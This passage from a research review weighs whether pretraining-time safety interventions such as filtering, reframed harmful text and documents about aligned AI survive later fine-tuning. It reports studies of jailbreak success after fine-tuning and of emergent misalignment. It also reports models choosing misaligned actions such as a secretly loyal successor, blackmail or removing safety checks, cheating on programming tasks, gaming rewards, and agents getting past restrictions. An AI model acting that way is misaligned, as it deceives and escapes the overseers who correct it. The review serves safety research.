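The arrows show the rates before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The smaller student with SafeLM as its teacher was less safe than the student it was compared with before fine-tuning and safer afterwards, which also supports testing after fine-tuning. But these students had ordinary pretraining and SafeLM was used only later, so they are weak evidence about pretraining a large model on reframed text.

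The benefit may be smaller in larger models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses* also tested pruned models, which had part of the network removed to reduce harmful output. Measured after training on Dolly, pruning lowered harmfulness by 88% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 59% in the 14-billion one and 32% in the 32-billion one. Pruning isn't a stance intervention, and the smallest model comes from a different family than the other two. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a 1.7-billion-parameter result will hold in larger models.

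### Surviving stance and surviving refusals

A low attack success rate after fine-tuning can come from a surviving critical stance or from surviving refusals. The safest untagged model in the ladder had read refusal dialogues throughout pretraining and then practised refusals again during instruction tuning. It would be surprising if that habit weren't harder to remove. In this invented example, two models have the same rate of harmful answers but have kept quite different things:

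| Answers to 100 harmful requests | Refuses | Discusses the harm critically | Answers something else | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on refusal dialogues | 70 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Pretrained on reframed text | 15 | 55 | 10 | 20 |

The third category matters for small models. *Beyond Safe Data* notes that these models may neither refuse nor comply, and instead produce something unrelated or incoherent. After fine-tuning on arithmetic, a weak model might respond to a harmful request with a calculation, and the judge would count that as a safety success.

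The same team came closest to testing rewriting alone, in their artificial world of compounds and health outcomes. They trained one model on data without the statements about how to cause a harmful outcome, and another on data that kept those statements but rewrote them to describe the outcome as dangerous. After benign fine-tuning, attacks succeeded in 43.2% of cases against the model trained on filtered data and 62.0% against the one trained on rewritten data. This reverses the order in Maini and colleagues' ladder.

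The conflict is less serious than it looks because the two settings differ. In the artificial world, the harmful answer is a fact, such as which compound causes heart failure, and the rewritten text still contains that fact. Once fine-tuning has weakened the refusals, the model can supply it. Many of the requests in the ladder ask for text that a model can write without special knowledge, so filtering offers less protection. The artificial models were also much smaller than those in the ladder. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that rewriting generally works better than filtering.

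Filtering works better when persistence means that knowledge stays absent. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on GSM8K math problems, and its accuracy on dangerous biology questions rose only from 24.63% to 25.19%. A model that had unlearned the biology after pretraining went from 28.07% to 36.25%. Fine-tuning on mathematics can uncover knowledge that a model has suppressed, but it can't teach the model biology it never read. A developer who judges by persistence therefore has to decide first whether knowledge or willingness should stay low.

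### What the criterion leaves out

The increase in attack success rate after fine-tuning is a poor measure of persistence on its own. Shang and colleagues tested an image-and-text model that had no extra safety training, and its attack success rate was 47.96% before fine-tuning and 46.83% after. Judged by the increase alone, it would be the most robust model in that comparison, even though it complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. Researchers should report the attack success rate both before and after fine-tuning.

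Another objection is that benign fine-tuning may only return a model to something like its base state, which a researcher could have tested with less work. Maini and colleagues' figures fit this. With ordinary decoding, their base models' rates were 44.1% for standard pretraining and 28.8% for safety pretraining, a gap of 15.3 points. After instruction tuning and GSM8K, the rates were 38.8% for raw data and 20.0% for the untagged package, a gap of 18.8 points. The two tests use different prompts, and the safety-pretrained models may differ in their tags, so the similarity could be a coincidence. If the similarity held for other models, researchers could test base models first and fine-tune only the promising ones.

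Persistence can also depend on steps that a downstream user may not take. Li and colleagues' own method inserts a short safety verdict after each stretch of pretraining text. After benign fine-tuning, their model had an attack success rate of 0%, but Li and colleagues had mixed a few of the original tuning examples into the new data and changed the prompt so that every answer began with a verdict. Without these two measures, the rate was 20.75%. A company that runs fine-tuning as a service could add them for its customers, but someone who downloads the weights would have to know about them and choose to use them.

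### The experiment that is missing

The most useful next experiment would compare models pretrained on raw text, filtered text, reframed text alone, and politely reworded text without criticism, plus one with refusal dialogues alone. Two copies of each model would then go through instruction tuning, one with safety examples and one without. If the reframed-text model stayed critical after tuning without safety examples, that would be much better evidence of a lasting stance than the ladder provides.

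The experimenter would then fine-tune every model on several harmless data sets, such as mathematics, general instructions, customer service and medical questions, and stop at several amounts of each. For data set d and n training examples, the benefit of reframing over filtering is

$$G(d,n) = ASR_{\text{filtered}}(d,n) - ASR_{\text{reframed}}(d,n)$$

If a reframed model's advantage G stays well above zero after fine-tuning on each of the four data sets, the model has kept a general benefit. If G is large after fine-tuning on mathematics but vanishes after fine-tuning on medical questions, the benefit depends on what the user teaches the model. The tester would also sort the harmless answers into refusals, critical discussion and irrelevant text, since G doesn't distinguish between them.

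Repeated training runs are essential. The shaded bands in Sam and colleagues' safety charts come from generating answers with five seeds, so they show the variation between samples from one model, not between separately trained models. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat. In that study, a pretraining run took 32 specialised processors six to seven days and a fine-tuning run took 4 of them about four hours, so one pretraining run used as much compute as about 300 fine-tuning runs. With ten instruction-tuned models, four data sets, three amounts and two seeds, the experiment would need 240 fine-tuning runs. Most of the compute would go to pretraining each model more than once, but without that, a gap of five points could still be due to chance in a single pretraining run.

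## Whether trained-in dispositions survive full post-training and contrary data

One pass through GSM8K is little training compared with full post-training, which can include millions of conversations and long runs of reinforcement learning. No one seems to have published an experiment that puts a model pretrained on reframed harmful text alone through full post-training. In the closest experiments, researchers train a model on documents about how AI systems behave, such as invented news articles in which an AI accepts or resists human control, then check whether the model's behaviour still reflects those documents after post-training.

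Documents about AI describe what an AI does, so a model can copy the behaviour directly when someone addresses it as an AI. A rewritten page about racism or fraud may never mention an AI, so the model would have to apply the page's critical attitude to its own answers. If later training removes a disposition that the documents spelled out, it would probably also remove one that reframed text only implies, but a disposition that survives in the first case might not survive in the second. The main reason for doubt is that SafeWeb contains 100 billion tokens, while none of the models below was trained on more than about 6 billion tokens of documents about AI.

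### Different documents, identical post-training

*Alignment Pretraining* measured dispositions with questions that describe a scenario and offer two actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of these questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each question, other language models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation, with one set showing the AI taking the aligned action and the other showing it taking the misaligned one.

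The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model got this mixture unchanged, and another got it without most text about AI. Others got the unchanged mixture with about 1% aligned or misaligned documents added. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning and preference training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the results with a system prompt telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

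| Documents about AI | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
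| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |

With the system prompt, the model trained on aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Persistence can be written as the share of the original gap that remains:

$$P = \frac{U_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{after}}}{U_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{before}}}$$

where U is the untreated model's rate of misaligned answers and T is the treated model's. Before post-training, the gap was 35.5 points. Afterwards it was 21.7 points without a system prompt, so P is 61%. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the rates were 41.0% and 12.4%, which makes P 81%. The weights are identical in both cases, so a persistence figure means little unless the researcher also gives the prompt.

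Adding aligned documents only in midtraining gave a better base model (6.0%) but a worse assistant (24.2% without a system prompt, a P of 28%). A developer who tested only the base models would have chosen the one that became the worse assistant. Adding the documents late doesn't by itself explain the worse result, because a model that got them even later, in an extra billion tokens after midtraining, ended at 15.2%.

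The aligned documents also had little competition from post-training, whose safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests and rarely dealt with deception or power-seeking by an AI. OLMo 2, a public model of about the same size that never saw these documents, scored 7.7% with the same system prompt, slightly better than the best unfiltered model with aligned documents. It differs in many other ways, but its score suggests that ordinary training can sometimes reach the same level.

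A further 1,503 questions came from a textbook for which the researchers had generated no documents. The results were similar, at 7.1% and 31.3% with the system prompt. This rules out simple memorisation of the scenarios, though Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote these questions, in the same format. On personality tests, which resemble the documents less, post-training removed most of the differences between the models.

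### Misaligned documents and a better-behaved assistant

The results for the model trained on misaligned documents throughout are hard to explain. This model was slightly worse than the unfiltered model before post-training but clearly better afterwards, at 20.9% against 33.5% with the system prompt. The gap was larger on the textbook questions (14.5% against 31.3%).

The researchers suggest that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier for post-training to remove, as Li and colleagues found with forum posts and toxicity. But the post-training data hardly addressed the behaviour in question, so it is unclear what would have removed it. The model's misalignment had also dropped sharply early in midtraining, while the proportion of misaligned documents in its training data stayed the same, so part of the change began before post-training.

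The models that received misaligned documents only in midtraining, or only just after it, both stayed worse than the unfiltered model, so misaligned documents don't reliably lead to a better assistant. Each variant had one pretraining run, so the reversal could be a peculiarity of one model. It is still a reason not to assume, when judging a stance intervention, that the ranking of the base models will predict the ranking of the assistants.

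### Silent data and contrary data

*Alignment Pretraining* trained the finished assistants further, both on data that did not address the disposition and on data that contradicted it. The first kind consisted of 1.9 million conversations about Python programming and multiple-choice questions. After this training, the models' rates of misaligned answers stayed close to their rates after post-training.

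The contrary data came from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data leads it to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered, filtered, aligned-documents and misaligned-documents models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They then asked the models open questions about other subjects, and GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

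All four models became broadly misaligned after each kind of training, and none was consistently more resistant. This includes the model trained on aligned documents, even though it started with a low rate of misalignment. After further training on risky financial advice, it recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

A model trained on reframed text, which explains why certain harms are wrong, could face the same problem if a company later fine-tuned it on careless advice about something else. We don't know whether a critical attitude to racism would survive that fine-tuning, and the result for documents about AI gives little reason for optimism.

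### Reasoning post-training without safety data

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After standard pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither.

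All three models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or amplify the effect of the documents. The models performed about equally well on tests of science and programming, so differences in general ability probably don't explain differences in alignment.

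The result depended on how closely the test resembled the documents:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Two-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining* | Expected order, but smaller gaps and high scores for all three |
| Seven chat evaluations | Aligned and misaligned documents gave similar results on five |
| Agentic tasks, in which the model acts over several steps | No significant difference on average |

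The seven chat evaluations included tests of deceiving users, blackmail and removing safety checks. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents both scored at least as high as the third copy on all seven. On one benchmark about long-term human well-being, the model with misaligned documents did better than the one with aligned documents. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents made AI alignment more prominent, which may matter more than how the AI in them behaves. That would also fit the odd result in the smaller models.

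The agentic tasks included programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. Different models did best on different tasks. Scores on most chat evaluations improved for all the models during reinforcement learning, which had a larger effect than the documents.

These results show that models can differ measurably on familiar questions without clearly behaving differently in a realistic task. OpenAI acknowledges that using more documents, or introducing them earlier, might have larger effects. The high scores on the two-choice questions also left less room for a difference to appear there.

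### A charter, a price and 164 examples

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used a task that let the researchers control exactly how far later data agreed with the documents. The model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It can follow a charter, which ranks crews by qualifications and by how much work they have had, or choose the cheapest crew. The charter never mentions cost, so the researchers could change only the prices to make the two motives favor the same crew or different ones.

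Researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They trained another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. After ordinary instruction tuning, they trained both copies to do the task on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fit both motives. They then tested the models on voyages where the two motives favoured different choices.

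| Documents in midtraining | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% follow the charter | 13% follow the charter |
| Profit | 92% choose by profit | 46% choose by profit |

The contrary examples made up just 2% of the fine-tuning data, but they were the only examples that indicated which motive to follow. In a more balanced test, 80% of the examples were ambiguous and 10% favoured each motive, and most of the benefit of midtraining still disappeared.

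Increasing the number of documents helped only slightly. The composition of the fine-tuning data mattered more at every amount of midtraining the researchers tried, up to 1 billion tokens, and in smaller models from another family. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, didn't respond to the documents at all.

Price also affected how often the model followed the charter. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model trained on charter documents kept choosing the charter's crew even as that crew became more expensive. After the 164 contrary examples, it followed the charter much less often when the charter's crew cost more. A test with only a small price difference could miss that change.

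### Rules without demonstrations

A developer can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so midtraining would be most useful if a model learned rules from documents and applied them without further examples. Baines and colleagues tested this by covering all seven of the charter's rules in the documents but leaving two out of the fine-tuning examples. This time, all the examples followed the charter.

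Models trained with and without the charter documents learned the five demonstrated rules equally well. On the other two rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with the same amount of general description.

A second setting, an invented programming language called Python 4, gave a worse result. Fine-tuning on some of the language's rules made the models less likely to follow the others, which they had only read about. If this holds for stance interventions, post-training that demonstrates criticism of racism might not preserve a critical attitude toward fraud, even if the pretraining text covered both.

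This is a reason to doubt that critical explanations alone are enough. The rewritten conversations and refusal dialogues in the Safety Pretraining recipe contain demonstrations of a kind, so their effects may last better than those of plain description. The charter experiment can't settle that, because its rules are arbitrary and a model can't work out one from the others, whereas moral attitudes may be more connected.

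### Reinforcement learning on an ambiguous task

The method of later training also mattered. For this test, Baines and colleagues trained a base version of Gemma 4 on the charter documents and added the resulting weight changes to the public assistant version. The documents raised the share of charter choices by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning mostly chose the cheapest crew whether or not they had been trained on the charter documents.

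One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever method most reliably gives the right answer. In an ambiguous task, finding the lowest price may be easier than applying a ranked list of rules. Training would then favour profit even if no example contradicted the charter. If so, a developer can't rule out conflict just by checking the data for bad examples.

When the model could reason in writing first, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one after it. The model often used the charter's rules to narrow down the choice, sometimes quoting their exact wording, then picked the cheapest crew anyway. It may have forgotten or disregarded some of the rules.

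### What models state and what they do

The two charter models in the main experiment, one at 90% and one at 13%, were nearly indistinguishable in conversation. Their answers showed equal knowledge of the rules, mentioned the charter about equally often, and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit at similar rates. Interviews alone would have suggested that the disposition had survived, although most of the behaviour had gone.

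Multiple-choice scenarios are only slightly closer to behaviour than interviews. A model that selects "report the error" has predicted what an AI assistant would do, but it hasn't reported anything. *Alignment Pretraining* acknowledges that its models were too weak for realistic agentic tasks. The stronger model at OpenAI could do them, and there the effect of the documents disappeared.

A model trained on reframed text could show the same gap between explaining a harm and refusing to commit it. It might explain that the well-poisoning accusation was false, then write a leaflet that repeats it about a minority today. Since reframed text is largely explanation, the model's tendency to explain the harm will probably outlast its tendency to refuse. A persistence test therefore needs to include requests for both the explanation and the leaflet.

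### Reflections beside real web text

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* is closer to a stance intervention because its training data include real harmful web pages. The researchers added short first-person reflections to all pages with a harmfulness score of 3 or more and to an equal amount of harmless text. The reflections came to about 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the data for the larger, 3-billion-parameter models, which trained on 500 billion tokens.

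One model got the reflections from the start of pretraining, another only at the end, and a third at both points. Of the two comparison models, one had ordinary pretraining and the other learned nothing from the harmful pages. All five were then trained on 300,000 conversations whose answers came from the same language model and charter as the reflections.

The early reflections had the clearest effect on moral dilemmas that the training data hadn't targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. The model with reflections from the start chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. In models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 2 points. Reflections added only at the end didn't improve these choices, but they were enough to make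 the model resist jailbreaks.

These benefits depended on post-training that matched the reflections. When the researchers kept the prompts but used ordinary answers, the advantage on the dilemmas didn't appear. They use the term "persona binding" for when the assistant successfully takes on the character the model learned in pretraining. In another test, they removed every post-training conversation that cited particular articles of the charter. The model with early reflections still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never did. Some of the pretraining had carried over, but most of the citations depended on later demonstrations.

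Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the charter's influence in every model, though it remained stronger in models with early reflections. Refusals were much less durable. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. Whether a model passes a persistence test could therefore depend on whether the test measures moral choices or responses to harmful requests.

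In a smaller experiment, models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on third-person reflections did about as well as ordinary models on questions about the charter, though they resisted jailbreaks slightly better. This is less encouraging for reframed text, because rewritten web pages also usually discuss a subject without speaking as the assistant. Training on such pages may need to be followed by post-training that explicitly connects their attitude with the assistant's own answers.

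*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also retrained the SafeLM base model on the paper's own conversations. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 33.2% to 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded, so some of the released model's safety seems to come from its particular post-training.

### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied concern for animal welfare, a value that ordinary safety training rarely covers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an existing assistant, on about 2,500 documents that linked AI systems with this concern. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Another language model graded both models' responses to 26 open questions on up to 13 points, such as whether they considered less harmful alternatives.

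| Unrelated instruction examples afterwards | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

By the persistence formula, with the signs reversed because a higher score is better, 17% of the gap remained after 2,500 examples and about 1% after 5,000. The final difference wasn't statistically significant.

In the table, however, the model trained on documents lost 29 points on compassion at first and then gained 4, while the other model gained 10 in the second half of training. The gap closed partly because the other model improved, perhaps because it learned to write fuller answers. A persistence score based only on the gap would not distinguish that improvement from a loss of compassion in the model trained on documents.

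In the original comparison, the first model also trained on far more relevant data than the second, 5.12 million tokens against 0.19 million. Its initial lead may therefore be due more to the amount of data than to the document format.

According to the abstract, the advantage disappeared, but according to the list of contributions, the gains survived fine-tuning. Another experiment in the study partly explains the second claim, because the model trained on animal documents still showed more compassion towards humans after instruction tuning than a control model trained on documents about urban density. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that ordinary instruction tuning greatly reduced compassion scores in one experiment, while reinforcement learning with a reward for general answer quality did not. The reinforcement learning result in the charter experiment therefore doesn't apply to every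 kind of reward.

### Why the results differ

The five experiments differ in so many ways that no single cause can explain the pattern:

| Study | Model size | Relevant tokens | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion | Instructions and preferences | Most of the gap on similar questions |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | 340 million | Reasoning, no safety data | Small gaps on similar questions, none on average in agentic tasks |
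| Baines and colleagues | About 110 billion | 190 million | Instructions, then the task | 90% with ambiguous data, 13% with contrary data |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | 3 billion | 2.7 billion | Matching conversations | A lead on new dilemmas |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 billion | 5 million | 5,000 unrelated examples | No significant gap |

Model size doesn't explain why the results differ. Contrary examples overrode the documents in the largest open model, while the benefit of reflections grew when the researchers increased both model size and training data. The amount of relevant text better explains the result of the animal study, which used about a thousandth as much as *Alignment Pretraining*. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training also matters, because they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant.

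The charter result probably depended on the content of the later data, since quantity can't explain how 164 short examples outweighed 190 million tokens. Dispositions lasted best when post-training supported them or didn't address them, and worst when it rewarded something else. The animal study is a partial exception, because unrelated examples closed its gap.

How closely the test resembles the training data also matters. The clearest lasting effects in *Alignment Pretraining* were on questions much like those the documents were based on. Fiction about good AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well on the same questions. The moral dilemmas in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* are better evidence of generalisation, but the model only chose between two written options.

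The *Alignment Pretraining* models are public, so another group could separate some of these causes without a new pretraining run. It could repeat the post-training once with a few contrary conversations and once with reasoning problems in place of safety data. Testing the resulting models on familiar and unfamiliar questions would show whether the later data or the unfamiliarity of the questions matters more.

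### What a claim of persistence has to state

"The effect survives post-training" is too vague to test. A useful claim about a reframed model would include the amount of reframed text, the comparison model, the kind and amount of later training, and how much of that training supports or contradicts the critical stance. It would also include how similar the test is to the training text and whether the model had to answer a question or carry out a task.

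In an invented example, a model pretrained on 20 billion tokens of reframed text writes requested propaganda leaflets 30 percentage points less often than a filtered model before post-training. After post-training on 2 million conversations, none of which involve propaganda, the gap is 18 points, so P is 60%. If 2% of the conversations instead contain one-sided persuasive writing, the gap is 3 points and P is 10%. Both persistence figures would be correct, so a developer would need to know which post-training was closer to their own.

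Contrary examples could easily enter real post-training data by accident. A request for a persuasive speech or a villain's monologue is often harmless, and a good answer adopts the voice that a critical stance discourages. If 2% of the 2.15 million conversations used in *Alignment Pretraining* were like this, there would be 43,000 contrary examples. A developer could count such examples before training, then train one copy of the model with them and one without to see how much the examples weaken the stance.

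## How the deciding outcome differs for misuse and for misalignment

People who disagree about the right criterion are often worried about different threats. Those worried about misuse, such as a terrorist using a downloaded model, want the model to resist elicitation, while those worried about misalignment, such as an AI agent deceiving its operators, want a disposition that survives post-training. Both can be right, because each criterion measures how a model responds to a different source of pressure towards harm. A developer therefore has to decide which threat the intervention is meant to address before choosing a criterion.

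### Misuse of a model with public weights

Someone trying to misuse the model can retrain it, change how it generates text and keep trying for as long as they like. The developer can't take the weights back once people have copied them. Resistance to elicitation should therefore decide whether the intervention succeeded, and the attacks used to test it should include adversarial fine-tuning.

The best supporting outcome is a lack of dangerous knowledge, because it is a reason to expect the resistance to last. EleutherAI, one of the groups behind *Deep Ignorance*, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb and so is unlikely to help even if it never refuses. Default output matters very little. Persistence through benign fine-tuning also matters very little, because an attacker has no reason to choose harmless data.

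By this standard, many encouraging results are incomplete. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on general benchmarks. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance, which they report as a 33% reduction. They left to later work the question of how much of this loss fine-tuning could reverse, which is what someone releasing the weights most needs to know.

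### Misuse of a hosted model

With a hosted model, an attacker writes prompts while the company can watch and intervene. The deciding outcome is how often the best prompts succeed against the whole system within a stated amount of effort. This success rate can reflect the benefit of SafeBeam, because the company controls decoding.

Retained knowledge can help prevent misuse, because a model that understands fraud can more easily notice a disguised request for fraudulent messages. But the same knowledge gives a successful attacker more to extract. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They found that filtering has most of its effect early on, so a developer could train the sensitive material back in later at reasonable cost, without two complete pretraining runs.

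They also expect filtering to strengthen a company's other safeguards. A model that never learned a subject would have to reason about it at length before answering, which would give a classifier more text to inspect. This prediction concerns more advanced models than the ones they trained.

### Accidental harm to ordinary users

In misalignment, nobody is trying to cause harm, so optimised prompts and adversarial fine-tuning hardly matter. The pressure comes from ordinary requests, some on sensitive subjects, and from customers who fine-tune the model for their own work. For a finished product, default output should decide whether the intervention succeeded. If customers will fine-tune the model first, the tester should measure the same output after benign fine-tuning.

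Knowledge is an important supporting outcome because ignorance can also hurt people. When Rathi and Radford asked models pretrained without medical text common health questions, the models rarely responded that they didn't know. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. The models had 1.8 billion parameters, and models of that size make many mistakes anyway. But a toxicity classifier would flag neither answer, so a count of harmful outputs should include false advice as well as abuse.

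### Misalignment

In misalignment, the pressure toward bad behavior comes from the model's own dispositions, including any that later training creates. The deciding outcome should therefore be whether a good disposition persists through the post-training the developer plans to use, judged by what the model does in realistic tasks.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh argue that what happens before post-training matters because a base model that has to play an AI assistant could settle on a genuinely aligned character or on one that only pretends to be aligned. Both characters would give the same answers during post-training, so the training would have nothing to correct. This argument is not an experimental result, but if it is right, good answers straight after post-training can't show which character the model has adopted.

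For misalignment, recognising harm is necessary but not sufficient. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) draws on evidence that a model can still internally represent a request as harmful after fine-tuning has stopped it from refusing. A model's stated values are no more reliable, since in Baines and colleagues' trading task a few contrary examples changed what the model did but hardly changed what it said it preferred. Resistance to jailbreaks matters little because nobody is asking for harm.

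| Case | Source of pressure | Deciding outcome | Supporting outcomes | Matters little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, public weights | A person who can change the model | Resistance to elicitation, including adversarial fine-tuning | Absence of dangerous knowledge | Default output, persistence through benign fine-tuning |
| Misuse, hosted model | A person who can write prompts | Resistance of the whole system to prompts | Recognition of harm; persistence, if customers can fine-tune | Tampering with the weights, except as evidence of missing knowledge |
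| Accidental harm | Ordinary requests and ordinary fine-tuning | Default output, after benign fine-tuning where customers do it | Knowledge and recognition | Optimised prompts, adversarial fine-tuning |
| Misalignment | The model's own dispositions | Persistence through full post-training, measured in tasks | Recognition of harm | Resistance to jailbreaks, harmful text from neutral prompts |

### When retained knowledge counts against success

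The same score on the same knowledge test can indicate success or failure, depending on how the information relates to the harm. If the information is itself harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, the intervention has failed when the model retains it. Retention is a success if the model needs the information to recognise and avoid harm.

*Deep Ignorance* gives the clearest explanation of why researchers reached opposite conclusions about filtering. Its filtered models resisted attempts to restore dangerous biology knowledge. Maini and colleagues, and the group that added forum posts to clean text, had found that models trained without harmful data were sometimes easier to attack, and suggested that a model may have to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

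*Deep Ignorance* proposes that this idea holds only for propensities, such as toxicity, attempted compliance with harmful requests or following a set of principles, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Scientific and engineering facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small part of its training data, so removing that part can prevent the model from learning them.

They offer this as speculation, and the evidence leaves room for doubt because the results on biology and on general harmfulness come from different models, filters and attacks. A stronger test would train two models on the same data set, with weapons biology removed for one and abusive text removed for the other, and then attack both with the same effort.

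Other reports draw a similar distinction but explain it differently. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) suggests that removing data may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts broad domains of knowledge with narrower behaviours. Both summarise other people's research, so they add little independent evidence. An extremist group's code words could help test which explanation is right, because using them is a simple, narrow behaviour that nonetheless requires precise knowledge from a small number of documents. If filtering durably stopped a model from using them, that would favour the explanation in *Deep Ignorance* over the other two.

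Rathi and Radford suggest that, after filtering, a model can refuse medical questions just by distinguishing words it has learned about from words it hasn't, but that toxicity is harder because the model has seen the same words in harmless contexts. Linear probes on the filtered models separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but they were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model might therefore learn to refuse a whole subject but not to make distinctions within it. A stance intervention depends on such distinctions, for example between a history of lynching and a defence of lynching.

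Even refusing the whole subject was difficult for some of the filtered models. The model trained on data with individual medical words removed refused medical questions roughly twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused anything else. The model trained on data with entire documents removed refused harmless general requests almost as often as medical ones. Maini and colleagues' filter also worked on whole texts, so the better result from removing individual words may not apply to it.

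For dispositions, adding good examples has worked better than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved the base model far more than removing most text about AI did, and doing both had about the same effect as adding the documents alone.

There is still a case for deleting some text about misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI could effectively deceive people or sabotage their work, which might make a model less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it. Rathi and Radford also mention material on how developers test and monitor models. But a model may discover some of this behaviour anyway. During reinforcement learning, for instance, it may find a way to earn a reward without doing the task, and it may be less able to recognise what is wrong with this if it has never read about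 the problem.

Reframing could satisfy both sides if it removed the method and kept the criticism. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published detailed reports on how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Such reports explain what went wrong and also describe how agents got past their restrictions. A rewritten version could keep the explanation and drop most of the detail about getting past restrictions. Nobody has tested whether a model trained on such a version would behave better than one that never saw the reports.

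### Harm in the voice itself

Abuse and propaganda belong to neither group, because they do harm through how they address people. A simple check is whether the output would still do harm if its facts were wrong. A weapon recipe with wrong quantities probably fails, but the leaflet about poisoned water could still get someone attacked. Some outputs need both voice and information. A romance fraudster, for example, has to sound affectionate and know when to ask for money.

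Deleting text does little to prevent this kind of harm, for the reasons *Deep Ignorance* gives. Resistance to adversarial fine-tuning is also a poor deciding outcome, because so few models would pass that the test would seldom help a developer choose between them. A person with the weights can write an abusive message without a model. The model mainly adds volume, since it can write thousands of messages in different styles, and a reframed model that starts complying after 500 training examples wouldn't prevent that.

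Default output is the better measure for most cases of voice harm, because many of the people hurt by a hostile voice never asked for it. For a hosted model, the deciding outcome is how often someone can obtain that voice with moderate effort. Knowledge of abuse should count in the model's favour in both cases, since a moderation tool has to understand abuse to detect it. The case for a stance intervention over filtering is strongest for voice harm, but experiments have yet to confirm it.

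Deciding which voice is harmful is also a political choice. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that a model can't produce information missing from its pretraining unless later training or a prompt supplies it. Rewriting may suit a censor even better than leaving information out. A government could have a model rewrite reports of a protest so that each one explains why the protesters were wrong, and a model trained on them would seem well informed. Developers who reframe text should therefore publish their rewriting prompts and the categories they apply them to, as Maini and colleagues did.

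### Whether the overlaps restore a single criterion

The four cases overlap. Fine-tuning a model for a harmful purpose can make it misaligned in general, as fine-tuning on careless advice did in *Alignment Pretraining*. For example, a model that a fraudster trains to deceive pensioners may also deceive the fraudster. This might suggest that resistance to harmful fine-tuning should be the deciding outcome in all four cases.

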